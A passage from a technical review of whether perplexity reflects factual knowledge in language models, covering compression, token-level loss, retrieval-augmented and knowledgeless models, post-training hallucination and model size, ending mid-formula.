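In *Compressing LLMs*, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) questioned judging compressed models by perplexity. They compressed Vicuna, a chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA models. Its perplexity hardly changed until pruning had removed 45–60% of the weights. On FreebaseQA, a closed-book set of trivia questions, they accepted a drop in score of up to 5%. Several pruning methods stayed within that limit with 20–25% of the weights removed, but none did at 30–35%. Even 8-bit quantisation, a mild form of compression, lowered the score by about 8–10%.

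The models did much better when the prompt included documents containing the answer. With these documents, the 7-billion-parameter version stayed within the 5% limit up to about 40% sparsity, and the 13-billion-parameter version up to about 50%. The models could still understand a question and find the answer in a text, so the failures without documents probably came from lost facts. Scores fell less abruptly on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, which Jaiswal and colleagues attribute to choosing an answer being easier than producing one.

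This comparison applies a strict limit to accuracy but judges perplexity only by whether its curve looks flat. It does not show how many facts a model loses for a given rise in perplexity, or whether compressed models with lower perplexity make fewer factual errors.

### Perplexity as a ranking

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, quantised the activations of four base models to 4 bits and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. They also asked the models 1,000 questions from each of two closed-book sets, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and counted only exact matches as correct.

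Most of their settings first multiply the activations by a rotation matrix, which spreads outliers over many numbers. They can also clip the largest values to make the step smaller. The table shows each model before and after compression, with the amount of clipping that gave the lowest perplexity. The rises in loss are calculated from the published perplexities.

| Model | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) | TriviaQA accuracy | NQ-Open accuracy |
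|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.81 → 8.36 | 0.07 | 56.2% → 50.3% | 21.5% → 18.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.39 → 10.86 | 0.15 | 35.5% → 29.6% | 14.4% → 11.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.90 → 8.67 | 0.09 | 47.3% → 41.1% | 22.4% → 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.73 → 9.27 | 0.06 | 53.4% → 45.9% | 18.0% → 16.0% |

Perplexity rose by 6–16% after compression, while accuracy fell by 10–23% of its original value. Base models rarely abstain, so they gave false answers to nearly all the questions they no longer answered correctly.

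Perplexity ranked compression settings very well by how much accuracy they lost. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared pairs of settings for the same model, and in 33 of 34 pairs the setting with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more closed-book accuracy. On Qwen3-4B, for example, a better rotation reduced perplexity from 10.29 to 8.67 and the loss of TriviaQA accuracy from 12.4 to 6.2 points.

Some of the settings were deliberately poor, which widened the range of perplexities. When two settings have similar perplexities, the one with the lower perplexity can still lose more points on TriviaQA. Llama-3.2-3B with 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations had a perplexity of 8.74 and lost 13.3 points. With its original weights but no clipping, it had a slightly higher perplexity, 8.84, but lost only 11.6 points.

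### Can the percentages be compared?

How closely a rise in perplexity matches a fall in accuracy depends on the scales used to measure them. For Qwen3-1.7B, a 16% rise in perplexity is the same change as a 6% rise in loss, from 2.24 to 2.39 nats. Similarly, the 17% fall in its TriviaQA accuracy is the same change as a 9% rise in its error rate, from 64.5% to 70.4%. Perplexity therefore seems to slightly understate the damage when compared with accuracy, but to overstate it when compared with the error rate.

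The drop in accuracy for a fixed rise in loss is more informative. In the table, TriviaQA accuracy fell by about 4 points per 0.1 nats in Qwen3-1.7B and by about 12 points in Gemma-2-2B. Differences between their tokenizers are too small to explain this threefold gap. Nobody could therefore have predicted one model's drop in accuracy from its perplexity and the other model's results.

The two Qwen3 models also allow a rough check of whether compression removes more facts than the rise in loss would suggest. They share a tokenizer, so their losses can be compared, and the uncompressed 1.7-billion-parameter model has a higher loss and lower accuracy than the uncompressed 4-billion-parameter one. A straight line between them predicts an accuracy of 41% on TriviaQA and 18% on NQ-Open at the loss of the compressed 4-billion-parameter model. That model scored 41.1% and 17.3%, so at this level of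 compression it recalled about as many facts as its loss would suggest. The damage seems surprisingly large mainly because a 10% rise in perplexity sounds harmless. This check uses only one pair of models, and a line through two points is a crude standard.

### Which answers disappear

At its best 4-bit setting, each model lost 139 to 164 of its original correct answers and gained 44 to 58 new ones. The answers a model lost tended to be the same across settings.

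To estimate how widely known a fact is, Sathyanarayanan and Xu counted how many of the other three uncompressed models answered the question correctly. The compressed models lost 43–51% of the correct answers that no other model gave. Of the correct answers that all three others also gave, Qwen3-1.7B lost 19% and the rest of the compressed models lost only 6–9%.

An answer that only one model gets right might be a lucky guess, which any disturbance could undo. Sathyanarayanan and Xu therefore also measured the probability each original model gave the correct answer. Among answers with similar probabilities, those that no other model got right were still lost far more often. The odds of losing an answer roughly halved with each additional model that got it right. Sathyanarayanan and Xu did not measure how often each fact appears in the training data, so the number of models that got it right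 is only a stand-in for that frequency.

### Equal perplexity, different damage

Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested whether the effect of rounding depends only on how much it changes the activations. They replaced the rounding errors with random noise of the same average power and retested two of the models, including Llama-3.2-3B without clipping.

| Disturbance | Perplexity | Correct answers lost, out of 777 |
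|---|---|---|
| Real rounding errors | 8.84 | 227 |
| Random noise of equal power | 8.94 | 506 |

The two versions differ by only 0.01 nats in loss, but the one with random noise lost more than twice as many answers. In another control, each rounding error kept its size but got a random sign. The model then lost 242 answers, about as many as with the real errors, so the extra damage must come from how the noise spreads over the activations. Qwen3-1.7B lost only slightly more answers with the noise than with the real errors (247 compared with 211). No developer would add such noise on purpose, but the Llama result shows that two versions of one model can have almost the same loss and very different error rates.

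Perplexity also became less reliable when the activations were not rotated. Without rotation, 4-bit models were unusable, so Sathyanarayanan and Xu used 6 bits and compared the results with rotated 4-bit versions. These are three of the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Setting | Perplexity | TriviaQA points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated, strong clipping | 14.19 | 11.7 |
| Not rotated | 14.98 | 23.0 |
| Rotated, random rounding | 16.80 | 22.5 |

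The version without rotation has only slightly higher perplexity than the first but lost about twice as much accuracy. It did no better than the last, whose perplexity is much higher. Sathyanarayanan and Xu attribute this to outliers, which make the step so large that many small values become zero, as in the example with the 70. This deletes part of the information rather than adding something like noise. The explanation is incomplete, because the other three models also had outliers but showed no such gap on the question-answering tests.

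### Rare words at two bits

*Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, October 2026) tested much stronger compression. It covered 27 models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters in GGUF, a file format many people use to run models on their own computers. Most were available at about 2.6 bits per weight. The models defined 429 rare English words, such as "pusillanimous", in one sentence each. A program searched the definitions for accepted synonyms, and two language models checked its results. The program was too strict, but its estimates of the relative losses were similar to the language models'.

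A compressed model may still use a word fluently when it can no longer define it. The uncompressed Granite-4.0-H-1B correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song. The 2-bit version replied that "dirge" was not a recognised English word and might be a misspelling of "dire", yet it wrote a sentence about taking "a dirge through Europe".

Singh and colleagues measured perplexity for nine of the compressed files. The rank correlation between the rise in perplexity at 2 bits and the share of definitions lost was 0.96, but two models with almost the same rise lost very different shares. Perplexity rose by 47.6% for Granite-4.0-H-1B and by 44.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Granite's share of correct definitions fell from 84% to 48%, while Qwen's fell from 90% to 87%.

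These results are compatible because a rank correlation ignores the size of the differences. Qwen2.5-7B had both the smaller rise in perplexity and the smaller loss of definitions, so this pair is in the right order, but other pairs are not. Qwen2.5-0.5B lost 20% of its definitions although its perplexity rose by only 26%. Larger models generally kept more of their definitions, so the same rise in perplexity suggests a greater loss in a small model than in a large one.

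Two other Qwen2.5 models, which share a tokenizer, had nearly equal perplexity after one was compressed. The 3-billion-parameter model at 3 bits had a perplexity of 15.4 and defined 47% of the words. The uncompressed 0.5-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 15.3 and defined 68%. The compressed model defined far fewer words than its loss would suggest, unlike Qwen3-4B in the earlier comparison. Compression had also raised its perplexity much more, by 70% compared with 10% for Qwen3-4B. Both Qwen2.5 models had been through instruction training, which can affect perplexity on Wikipedia text, so this comparison is less reliable than one between base models.

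Singh and colleagues also tested 100 common words. In six of the eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, compression damaged definitions of rare words significantly more than those of common words, so the difficulty of defining words does not fully explain the losses. By contrast, the standard 4-bit files caused no significant loss of definitions in any model with at least a billion parameters.

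### Why some studies find that knowledge survives

Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about which abilities suffer most. They compared pruning, quantisation and distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. When they pruned half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights using the Wanda method, the model kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40% of its score on reasoning tests. When they instead quantised the model to 4-bit weights, it kept more than 99% of its knowledge score.

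All of their knowledge tests are multiple-choice, however, so a model with none of the tested knowledge would still score about 25% by chance on those with four options. The last column of this table subtracts these 25 points from the multiple-choice scores before comparing the original and pruned models.

| Test | Original score | Pruned score | Share of score kept | Share kept above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
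| MMLU (exam questions) | 61.4% | 40.6% | 66% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 79.1% | 68.2% | 86% | 80% |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 33.3% | 23.3% | 70% | None |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 76.8% | 19.5% | 25% | 25% |

The pruned model does no better than guessing on GPQA-Diamond, although this seems to be the most robust of the reasoning tests. Von Rad and colleagues attribute its apparent robustness to the multiple-choice format. The adjustment makes knowledge look more fragile, but MMLU still holds up better than GSM8K. Small errors have more chances to accumulate in a long calculation than in a short factual answer. HellaSwag, which contributes to the high knowledge score, tests common sense more than memory for facts.

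Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found only modest damage in *Through a Compressed Lens*, and format cannot explain this result because their models had to produce the answers. The researchers gave Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B prompts built from a subject and a relation, such as a person and their mother. Accuracy fell consistently with 4-bit weights but stayed close to the original with 8-bit weights. Some measures of recall occasionally improved.

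Wang and colleagues compressed their models less heavily than the two 2026 studies that found large losses. They left the activations uncompressed and did not go below 4 bits. Their models were also larger than the models that lost the most facts. The choice of facts may matter too, because recall fell more for relations that the original model had not fully learned. A test made up mostly of well-known facts would therefore show little loss.

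Rare facts may not always disappear first. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and 11 compression methods on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity. Under moderate compression, the models were still most accurate on popular facts, but their accuracy on these usually fell by a larger proportion than their accuracy on rare facts. This pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

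The studies may disagree partly because they count different things. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions about popular subjects and 10 of 100 about obscure ones. After compression, it loses 12 of the popular answers and 4 of the obscure ones, and gains 2 new answers in each group. Wu and colleagues' main measure compares total accuracy before and after, so both groups keep 80%. Sathyanarayanan and Xu counted only the lost answers, which gives 24% for the popular group and 40% for the obscure one. New answers cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Wu and colleagues also found fewer losses among rare facts when they counted lost answers separately. Some correct answers about obscure subjects may also be guesses from general patterns, such as a person's nationality from their name, which may survive compression better than individual facts.

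In this study, even mild compression made 22% to 35% of the previously correct PopQA answers wrong, at settings where standard measures showed little damage. The models' median confidence in these new wrong answers was about 0.4 to 0.6 under mild to moderate compression, so a rule that withholds answers with confidence below 0.3 would let at least half of them through.

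## Measuring loss only where the text states a fact

Compression can remove many facts from a model while raising its perplexity by only about 10%. Perplexity averages over every token, and only a minority of tokens state facts. Several research groups have therefore measured loss only on selected tokens, or kept facts out of a model's training and examined how its loss and answers changed.

### The arithmetic of averaging

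Suppose that 5% of the tokens in a text carry facts and have an average loss of 4 nats, while the others average 2 nats. The loss on the whole text is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.10 nats. Further training could lower it to 2.05 in any of these ways:

| Change | Factual tokens | Other tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.10 |
| Better on facts only | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
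| Better on everything else only | 4.00 | 1.947 | 2.05 |
| Worse on facts, better on everything else | 5.00 | 1.895 | 2.05 |

In the second row, the typical probability of a correct factual token rises from 1.8% to 5.0%. In the third row, the model has learned no facts but gives each of the other tokens about 5% more probability (for example, 0.527 instead of 0.500). In the last row, the model has lost much of its factual knowledge. Even predicting every factual token with certainty would lower the average loss only to 1.90.

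Average loss can still predict accuracy well when both kinds of token improve together, as they probably did in Du and colleagues' models.

Averaging also weakens the training signal. Veličković and colleagues argue that, in the copying task with one flipped bit, the gradient for the wrongly copied string tends to zero as the string gets longer. Training uses the gradient to calculate each adjustment to the parameters, so a model that copies long strings almost perfectly would get very little correction for the one bit it copies wrongly.

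### Sudden drops behind a smooth average

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the loss on individual tokens of a fixed validation text while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens. The average loss fell smoothly. The loss on a single token typically stayed high for a while, dropped within a short part of the run and then levelled off. They described each curve with the formula

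token loss at step a ≈ final level + drop × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))]

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, τ is the step at the middle of the drop, and λ sets how steep it is.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, the loss on a given token dropped at about the same time, so the timing seems to depend mainly on the token and its context. Many of these drops came early in training, and progressively fewer came later. The drops had similar shapes, so the researchers could use one typical drop and the distribution of drop times to reconstruct how fast the average loss fell. They found the same pattern in 50 runs with different amounts of training data and in 60 runs with models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters.

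Sudden drops in the loss on individual tokens can add up to a smooth curve in the average. If each token in a 1,000-token text drops from 6 nats to 1 in a single step, and ten tokens drop at each stage, the average falls by 0.05 nats at each of 100 stages. The average alone doesn't show whether the token that gives the year of a treaty dropped at stage 3 or at stage 90, and until it drops the model will probably get the year wrong.

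Wang and colleagues did not separate factual tokens from others or test factual accuracy. Not every token follows the pattern. The loss on some never drops, and the curves they fitted allow for losses that rise. But the long plateau and sudden fall in loss resemble what Zucchet and colleagues saw when models learned invented biographies.

Learning times can also guide the choice of training data. Wang and colleagues gave more weight to documents with many tokens whose loss was expected to drop in the next part of training, and validation loss fell 11% faster. The gain could have come from any kind of token, so the model may not have learned facts faster.

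### Finding the tokens that carry facts

Measuring loss on facts alone requires a rule for picking out the tokens that carry factual knowledge. One approach is to tag the names of people, places and organisations. *LMEnt* does this for the whole of English Wikipedia by combining hyperlinks, a program that matches names to database entries, and another that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. A plain text search misses such phrases, and it confuses Buffalo the city with Buffalo the football team. When *LMEnt* compared the two methods for retrieving passages about particular subjects, as few as 27% of the passages found by text search were about the right subject, compared with more than 97% of those found using the tags. *LMEnt* uses the tags to trace where a subject appears in a model's training data, but a measure of factual loss would need equally careful tagging.

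Even perfect tags would mark names instead of facts. When an article about Josh Allen mentions "Allen" for the tenth time, predicting the name requires no knowledge of football. But dates and quantities often state facts without naming anything.

Another approach is to measure loss only on answer spans, the pieces of text that answer a question. In a question set, the span is the reference answer, and the loss on it is the gold-answer loss. For ordinary text, *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a large language model to annotate a small sample of documents, then trained a smaller model to mark spans in the rest. Each span is the shortest piece of text that fully answers a question.

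The weakness of this approach is that annotators disagree about what counts as a fact. Feldman and colleagues extracted about 240 million facts from about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, while an older method that accepts only facts of the form "subject, relation, value" extracted about 145 million from the same text. The larger count is one fact for every 12 or 13 tokens, so the share of factual tokens in an encyclopedia may well be higher than the 5% in the example above.

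Researchers can also select tokens without defining what counts as a fact, by comparing a model's predictions of each token with and without a relevant source in the context. Tokens that become much more probable with the source depend on its information. The method misses facts that the model already predicts well without the source, so the tokens it selects depend on which model is used.

The number of tokens selected also depends on how large an improvement the researcher requires. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024), doubling the context length lowered the loss on more than 40% of tokens in almost every setting, so a rule that accepted any improvement would select a large share of the text. A strict rule can select too few tokens for a stable average. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips texts with fewer than 10 selected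 tokens because their perplexity sometimes becomes extremely large.

All these methods compare the model's prediction with the exact words of the text. If an article uses "the United States" and the model gives most of its probability to "America", the loss is high even though "America" is also correct.

### Key tokens in long texts

The strongest evidence that the choice of tokens matters comes from tests of reading long documents. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) first tested two models, with prompts of various lengths, on LongEval, where a model reads a long list of lines and reports the number in one of them. The reference reply repeats part of the question before giving the number. Perplexity on the number correlated strongly with accuracy, while perplexity on the rest of the reply barely correlated with it.

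Ordinary documents do not come with marked answers, so Fang and colleagues selected tokens by comparing two predictions from a large model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct. One used the whole preceding text and the other only the last 4,096 tokens. They call a token a key token if it meets two conditions:

- Its log probability is more than 2 nats higher with the whole text, so it becomes at least 7.4 times as probable.
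- Its log probability with the whole text is above −2, which means a probability of at least 13.5%. This excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with the whole text.

On the LongEval replies, the improvement alone separated answer tokens from the others with 85.6% accuracy. Using both measures raised accuracy to 98.2%.

Fang and colleagues then computed the perplexity of various models on 50 government reports and compared it with the models' scores on three tests of long-text ability. One of these, LongBench, consists mainly of realistic tasks, such as answering questions about several documents, while the other two consist mainly of artificial search tasks.

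| Tokens used for perplexity | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with equal weight | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| All, weighted by improvement | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Key tokens only | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

Fewer than 10% of the tokens in the reports improved by more than 2 nats, but perplexity on the key tokens predicted the scores far better than perplexity on the whole text did.

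This result does not carry over directly to factual recall. The key tokens are the ones a model can predict by using information from much earlier in the document, and the three tests also measure how well a model uses such information, but trivia questions come with no document. Ordinary perplexity may also have done badly here partly because the models did not all use the same tokenizer.

The selected tokens have to match the ability being measured. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) applied Fang and colleagues' method to short texts of written-out reasoning. The resulting measure correlated less strongly with performance than ordinary perplexity did (0.60 to 0.62 in absolute value, compared with 0.82). A comparable measure of factual recall would have to select tokens that state facts not given earlier in the text.

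Fang and colleagues also changed the training loss, giving up to five times the normal weight to tokens that distant text made more probable. After 200 steps of further training on books with this loss, Llama-2-7B answered 46% of LongEval questions correctly, compared with 24% after training with the ordinary loss. When the training data was scientific papers, the difference was only 2 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues doubled the weight of words that appear in answers and found no improvement in recall of new documents. Giving more weight to well-chosen tokens may therefore help a model use the text it is reading, but not memorise new text.

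### Models that look facts up

In a limited-memory model, an external database holds many of the facts that an ordinary model would have to memorise. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained such models on Wikipedia text with database lookups added. Where the text gives Napoleon's date of birth, for example, a query and the value it returns appear just before the date. The loss excludes the returned value, so the model learns to look up the date instead of memorising it. When the trained model writes a query, a program fetches the value and the model continues from there.

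Zhao and colleagues compared these models with ordinary ones of the same size trained on the same text. The FActScores are percentages, measured on generated biographies. T-REx is a set of short factual statements for models to complete.

| Model | FActScore | T-REx, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 176 million parameters, ordinary | 10.1 | 46.3 |
| 176 million parameters, with lookups | 30.6 | 54.1 |
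| 382 million parameters, ordinary | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| 382 million parameters, with lookups | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0 | 60.5 |

The 382-million-parameter model's biographies contained about as many facts as before (33.7 compared with 32.4), so it did not improve by writing less. It performed nearly as well as a model 18 times its size, but about two thirds of its statements were still unsupported.

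The models with lookups also had lower perplexity than the ordinary ones on all three versions of the measure that Zhao and colleagues calculated. The first supplied the correct values, the second used the values that the model's own queries returned, and the third included the loss on the queries but omitted the returned values. Once a value is in the context, the words that follow are easier to predict.

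Feldman and colleagues replaced the written queries with vectors taken from the model's internal state. Their 360-million-parameter model had lower perplexity than a published model with the same architecture trained on 40 times as much data. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, Feldman's model scored about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In these experiments, lower perplexity accompanies fewer errors, but both depend on the database, so the loss no longer indicates how many facts the parameters hold. If an evaluator supplies the correct values when measuring perplexity, the result also excludes any errors caused by failed lookups.

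### Models that never learn the names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, removed facts without providing a database. They replaced names in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184, using the same placeholder each time a name appeared in a document. Their tagger missed 10–13% of the names, and they deliberately kept dates and numbers. They then trained pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, one on the original text and one on the altered text, and fine-tuned both for each test. When a user asks a question, a program replaces the names in it and restores them in the answer.

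The knowledgeless models had a higher pretraining loss at every size. Without documents, they could answer almost nothing. In a closed-book version of LAMA, a set of factual statements to complete, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 3.9%, compared with 34.7% for its ordinary counterpart. When the prompt included passages from a Wikipedia search, the result reversed. These are the results for 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 10 billion tokens:

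| Question set | Model | Score | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Ordinary | 35.7 | 11% |
| Natural Questions | Knowledgeless | 44.9 | 19% |
| TriviaQA | Ordinary | 52.8 | 10% |
| TriviaQA | Knowledgeless | 63.4 | 17% |

If the score is the percentage of all questions answered correctly, wrong answers fell from about 53 to 36 per 100 on Natural Questions and from about 37 to 20 on TriviaQA. This is partly because the knowledgeless models abstained more often, but they also gave more right answers, probably because they had few memorised facts to use in place of the passages.

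The model with the higher loss therefore made fewer errors when it had documents and far more when it did not. But the two losses are not strictly comparable, because each was measured on that model's own version of the text. A placeholder's number may also be hard to predict when it first appears, which would raise the loss without making the model worse at language. The experiment is stronger evidence that factual recall can be separated from the use of documents than that a higher loss improves answers.

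### Equal loss on the right answer

Fang and colleagues attribute perplexity's failure to averaging over the wrong tokens, but the loss on a single answer can also mislead, as Veličković and colleagues showed with yes-or-no questions.

The loss on a factual token also ignores how the model divides the remaining probability among wrong answers. Suppose that two models each give the correct answer to a question a probability of 0.4. Model A gives six wrong answers 0.1 each. Model B gives a single wrong answer 0.5 and spreads the last 0.1 thinly over many others. Treating each answer as one token, the results are:

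| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the correct answer | 0.92 nats | 0.92 nats |
| Most probable wrong answer | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Greedy decoding | Right | Wrong |
| Chance of a wrong answer when sampling | 60% | 60% |
| Rule that withholds answers below 0.45 | Abstains | Gives the wrong answer |

The loss on the correct answer determines the error rate for sampling but not for greedy decoding. Greedy decoding is always right when the loss is below 0.69 nats, because the correct answer then has a probability above 0.5. On a question with four options and no other possible replies, it is always wrong above 1.39 nats, because the correct option then has a probability below 0.25. Between these limits, the result depends on whether a wrong option is more probable than the correct one.

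*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the probabilities of the wrong answers matter in practice. The study tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated, for each question, the correlation between the models' scores and the amount of computation used to train them. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the correct answer. That share fell to about 40% when the score was the probability of the correct answer divided by the total probability of all the options. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

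The wrong options caused the change. More computation usually raised the probability of both correct and incorrect options, probably because models learned what kind of answer was suitable. But among questions where the correct option had the same probability, the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these variations do not cancel out over many questions, because a change in a wrong option matters only if the model might choose that option over the correct one. But Du and colleagues found a very regular curve for TriviaQA as a whole, so the total may be predictable even when results on single questions are not. Schaeffer and colleagues also used compute instead of loss, and tested only multiple-choice questions, which have far fewer possible wrong answers than open questions.

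### Testing and suppressing rival answers

An evaluator can compare the probabilities a model gives to a true statement and a false one, as the FACTOR benchmark does. *Beyond Perplexity* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) adapts this method to test what a model has learned from a particular set of documents. In its KR-Test (knowledge retention test), a language model is given a passage and writes a short context with two continuations of similar length and style, one true and one false. In an item about a fungus reported from Turkey, the true continuation says that its North American range extends north to Alaska, and the false one says that it extends only to the southern United States. The model being tested passes an item if it gives the true continuation the higher probability.

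GPT-4o mini chose correctly 99.56% of the time when it could read the source passage, so nearly all the items have a clear answer. Pretrained models without the passage did little better than guessing.

Zibakhsh and colleagues used the test to compare two ways of fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on Wikipedia articles. One added trainable parameters to the attention layers, and the other added the same number to the feed-forward networks. The model with parameters added to its feed-forward networks retained more facts, and they report that perplexity would not have revealed this difference.

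The test compares the true continuation with only one false continuation per fact. If that false continuation is one of Model B's improbable wrong answers, Model B would pass even though greedy decoding produces a different false answer. The comparison also stops at the length of the shorter continuation, so the last words of the longer one do not count. Zibakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that passing does not guarantee a correct answer when the model generates text freely.

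*PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) used beam search to find the strongest rivals to the correct answer. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step and so produces a list of candidates. On PopQA, Qwen3-4B answered 13.1% of questions correctly, but the correct answer was among its candidates for 31.6%. For many questions, the model therefore gave the correct answer some probability but gave a wrong answer more.

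Liu and colleagues attribute such errors to some facts appearing more often than others. In their example, the training text says that brand A's shoes are red a thousand times as often as it says that brand B's are blue. A model may learn to continue "shoes are" with "red" for any brand. If it predicts "red" with a probability of 1,000/1,001, its loss on "blue" is 6.9 nats, but its average loss on the colour is only 0.008 nats. The error about brand B would therefore have little effect even on an average over factual tokens alone. The training text in this example contains no false statement, so the error differs from the imitated misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

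The PretrainRL method continues training a base model by raising the probability of the correct answer relative to the false candidates from beam search, while also applying the ordinary loss to the true statement. The table compares this method with continued training on the ordinary loss alone, using facts from the Wikidata database.

| Model and training | Correct answer among candidates | Correct answer given |
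|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 67.0% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary loss | 79.3% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, PretrainRL | 79.0% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 70.4% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary loss | 78.8% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, PretrainRL | 77.1% | 47.6% |

Models trained with PretrainRL gave the correct answer 9 to 16 points more often than models trained the ordinary way, although the correct answer was no more often among their candidates. This would be expected if models had erred mainly because they assigned a false answer a higher probability than the correct one.

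However, the comparison does not hold the loss on the correct answer constant. When the correct answer was among the candidates, its average probability was also higher after PretrainRL (7.2% compared with 2.6% for Qwen3-4B), so the lower probability of wrong answers may account for only part of the gain. Training to suppress falsehoods without also using the ordinary loss on true statements was less reliable, and it lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PopQA from 13.1% to 9.7%. Liu and colleagues explain that when the truth starts with a very low probability, this kind of training tends to reduce the falsehood's probability further instead of raising the truth's.

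## Factual errors in fine-tuned and deployed models

PretrainRL, like most of the methods described so far, works on base models, which few people use directly. Before release, developers train a base model further, and many also connect it to a search engine. A loss measured at the end of pretraining reflects neither step, although both change how many false statements users see.

### Between the base model and the user

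Instruction tuning trains a base model on example requests and good replies, so it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Both methods can teach a model when to abstain from answering. After training that penalised false answers, Qwen3-8B abstained on more than half of the questions in one set.

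Reinforcement learning can also teach a model new falsehoods. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and questions about stories and articles (QuALITY). The models reasoned in writing before they answered, and the reward depended only on the final answer. A model that correctly names Mount Everest therefore earns the full reward even if its reasoning places the mountain in Arizona. Training makes the whole text more probable, including the false claim.

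Atmakuru and Goyal turned such claims into multiple-choice questions, each with the false claim and three plausible distractors as options. After the reward, models chose the false claim 4.8 percentage points more often on average. For false claims about questions outside the training set, the increase was only 0.2 points. Models remembered claims they had retracted later in their reasoning just as well as the others, and they became less likely to abstain when asked about rewarded claims. A model that chooses a claim from a list may not state it in a free answer, so the size of the effect on users is unknown. Accuracy on test questions improved during the same kind of training, so a model can answer more questions correctly while also learning falsehoods.

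Search lets a model copy an answer from a web page instead of recalling it, but the model still needs some knowledge to search well. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about "MCP", which in context clearly means the Model Context Protocol. A model that doesn't know the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

### Model size as a substitute for loss

Most developers do not publish losses that outsiders can compare, so researchers who study released models often use the number of parameters instead. Larger models usually have lower loss, but loss also depends on how much text a model was trained on and how good that text was. Many companies do not disclose their models' sizes either.

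*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Some asked for facts such as the founding year of a little-known museum. The share of correct answers rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size, and this fit explained 91% of the variation (R² = 0.91).

Individual models still differ greatly, despite the close fit over such a wide range. When Li estimated a model's size from its accuracy, the 90% prediction interval extended about threefold in each direction. A model estimated to have 100 billion parameters could therefore have between about 33 billion and 300 billion. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, while active parameters explained only 41%.

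Newer models were hardly more accurate on Li's questions than older models of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while scores on GPQA Diamond's difficult science questions rose by about 2 points a month at a given size. Better data and training methods may well have lowered the newer models' loss too. If so, loss fell without much gain in recall of obscure facts, but Li compared models by size and did not measure loss, so the results cannot confirm this.

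A model's size is also a poor guide to how often it answers. Claude Opus's accuracy rose from 51.1% in version 4 to 73.5% in version 4.6, then fell to 61.9% in version 4.8. Li attributes the fall mainly to more frequent refusals, which count as failures here, as false answers do.

### One model with many error rates

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) also considered the topic of the question. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and estimated how common each topic is in training data by counting the works about it in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly publications. Climate change has about 1.2 million works, and school dropout prevention in rural areas has 32.

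A program called SourceVerify compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with published records, and a language model judged whether the work was relevant. Multiplying the two results gives a quality score from 0 to 1. SourceVerify agreed with human reviewers on 94.4% of ratings, and each of its mistakes was a failure to confirm a real work.

For 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

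quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

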